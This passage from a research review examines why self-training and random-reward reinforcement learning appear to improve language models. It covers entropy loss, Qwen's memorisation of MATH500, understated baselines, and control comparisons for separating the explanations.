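Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested what breaks this balance. In each of five rounds, they had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions, then fine-tuned it on its answers. Their standard version used top-p sampling at 0.95 and trained on the answers for two epochs. To measure added confidence, they tracked the entropy of the model's next-token distributions on its own answers. A value of 1 in the table means the entropy stayed the same from round to round.

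| Training in each round | Share of entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated sampling | 0.795 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 0.856 |
| Two passes over half of the answers, truncated sampling | 0.881 |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 0.944 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 1.003 |

The run with half of the answers takes as many training steps as a single pass over all of them but loses more entropy, so repetition has an effect beyond the amount of training. Repetition accounts for most of the added confidence, and truncation accounts for the rest. Truncation also reinforces itself. When one token has at least 95% of the probability, the program always picks it, and this happened at 73% of steps at the start and 90% after five rounds. Both versions with exact sampling used only one random seed, but the results agree with the formula.

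Accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions barely changed under the standard version, from 57.3% to 56.7%. Lower randomness alone could not have raised it, because the test took the highest-scoring option, and changing only the temperature doesn't change which option that is. In a test that samples answers, the same added confidence could look like an improvement. Here it came with a drop in accuracy, from 86.7% to 80.0%, among the fifth of questions where the model was most confident.

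Zhang and colleagues used truncation and made about eight passes over their data, so the formula gives no reason to expect their training to be neutral.

### Rewards assigned by coin flip

Reinforcement learning with random rewards should also have no effect on average, because when the reward is independent of the answer, the expected update is the average reward times the zero in the formula above. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found large gains when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 0 or 1 at random. The table shows the gains on MATH500, where the model started at 49.4% accuracy.

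| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| A final answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Majority labels, which much of the self-training described earlier uses, beat coin flips by only 5.7 points. Most of their gain on this model and test can therefore be obtained without information about which answer the model prefers or which is correct.

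The gains depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models hardly improved with random rewards, and some got worse. When Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on several model families, it also often failed outside the Qwen family.

They trace part of the difference to a habit of writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same for each kind of answer, this shift would have added about 10 points, or nearly half of the gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%, but the same opening reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

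It is less clear why random rewards strengthen a habit. GRPO clips its updates, which limits how far a token's probability can rise in proportion to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, but a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours what the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, their main runs showed no comparable gain, and performance in runs with other random seeds rose or fell by chance.

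Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that algorithms without this bias left accuracy flat under random rewards. But GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another, so the bias does not reliably lead to better answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that clipping is too weak to provide a useful learning signal and find that it mainly lowers entropy, which doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and suggest that accurate models are harmed less by random rewards because they give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded.

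### Test questions the model has already seen

Another explanation is that Qwen had memorised the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench questions released in May 2025, after the model came out, Qwen reproduced none and answered 2% correctly.

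Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards gave steady gains, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Qwen2.5 models trained on misleading rewards and identified middle layers that trigger the retrieval of memorised solutions.

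Memorisation is a particular problem for research on self-rewards. A memorised solution usually has a high probability and is usually correct, so selection by log-probability will favour it. A test the model has seen can therefore make confidence look like a better guide to correctness than it would be on new questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 is one of the most common pairings in the experiments on power sampling and majority labels, so results from other models and tests are more informative.

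But memorisation can't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems to compare two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after the start of the next stage, which used more task-focused data. Both trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had generated the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average, and the earlier version gained 2.9. Since both trained on the same answers, the quality of those answers, which Chen, Li and colleagues emphasise, can't explain this difference.

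The gains varied greatly between runs. With answers from the earlier version, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, but its average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. The average is the fairer measure because the best run overstates the effect, as the best checkpoints do in the SFT-Sharpening experiment.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a maths problem, show its reasoning and give the answer in a set format, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without that instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. Because the questions contained no real problems, the training could improve only general habits, such as reasoning before answering or following the format.

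According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), misleading rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task, and the model almost never used code on either. Switching to code therefore can't explain those gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the cause as unsettled because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

### Understated baselines

Some reported gains depend on a low baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with official figures and standardised evaluations. In most of the papers, the model's reported score before training was well below those figures. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original model did under a proper evaluation. They suggest that the causes include unsuitable temperatures, short token limits, missing worked examples in the prompt,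 and programs that failed to recognise correct answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a reported MATH500 score of about 64%, higher than the 49.4% baseline used to calculate the random-reward gain. With the higher baseline, the gain shrinks from 21.4 points to about 6.5. That figure isn't reliable either, because a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score. Finding the true difference requires testing both models under the same good settings.

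The prompt alone can have a large effect on scores. Shao and colleagues found that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could greatly improve the untrained model's score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard markup around a user's message, sharply reduced the accuracy of Qwen models that had never trained on conversations. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about the same as the original model did with greedy decoding and no template, so much of the apparent gain came from adapting to a format. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect improved capability.

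### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Each of these comparisons removes one alternative to the claim that selection found better answers.

| Comparison | Likely source of the gain if it disappears |
|---|---|
| The base model with a tuned temperature, truncation, prompt and token limit | Decoding settings or format |
| The base model with equal compute | Extra samples or longer answers |
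| A model trained on randomly chosen samples | Training on any of the model's own answers |
| Several model families | Habits or memorised data specific to one family |
| Questions newer than the model | Memorised answers |

An equal-compute comparison must count the samples used to produce the training data as well as those drawn at answer time. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reproduces published comparisons with matched budgets and separates the effect of the budget from the effects of changes in prompt template, grader and dataset version.

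A control trained on randomly chosen samples should match the selected ones in number, temperature, truncation and training passes, since each of these can change the model. Sumit and colleagues made such a comparison by training on either the more confident half of the answers or a random half. Accuracy was almost the same (56.2% and 56.4%), but the confident half made the model more overconfident. They used only one seed for the confident half, and a model answering factual questions may have little to gain from selection.

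For reinforcement learning, the matching control is a random reward. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that a random reward did worse on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than three rewards based on confidence or agreement. This comparison is better evidence for those rewards than a comparison with the untrained model. Because random-reward runs vary so much, researchers need to average several.

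New test questions are often scarce. AIME 2025 came out after the models that Shao and colleagues trained. Training with rewards other than the true answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on it by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The test has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and these results can't distinguish a small gain from none. Generated problems avoid the shortage, but they cover a narrower range of skills.
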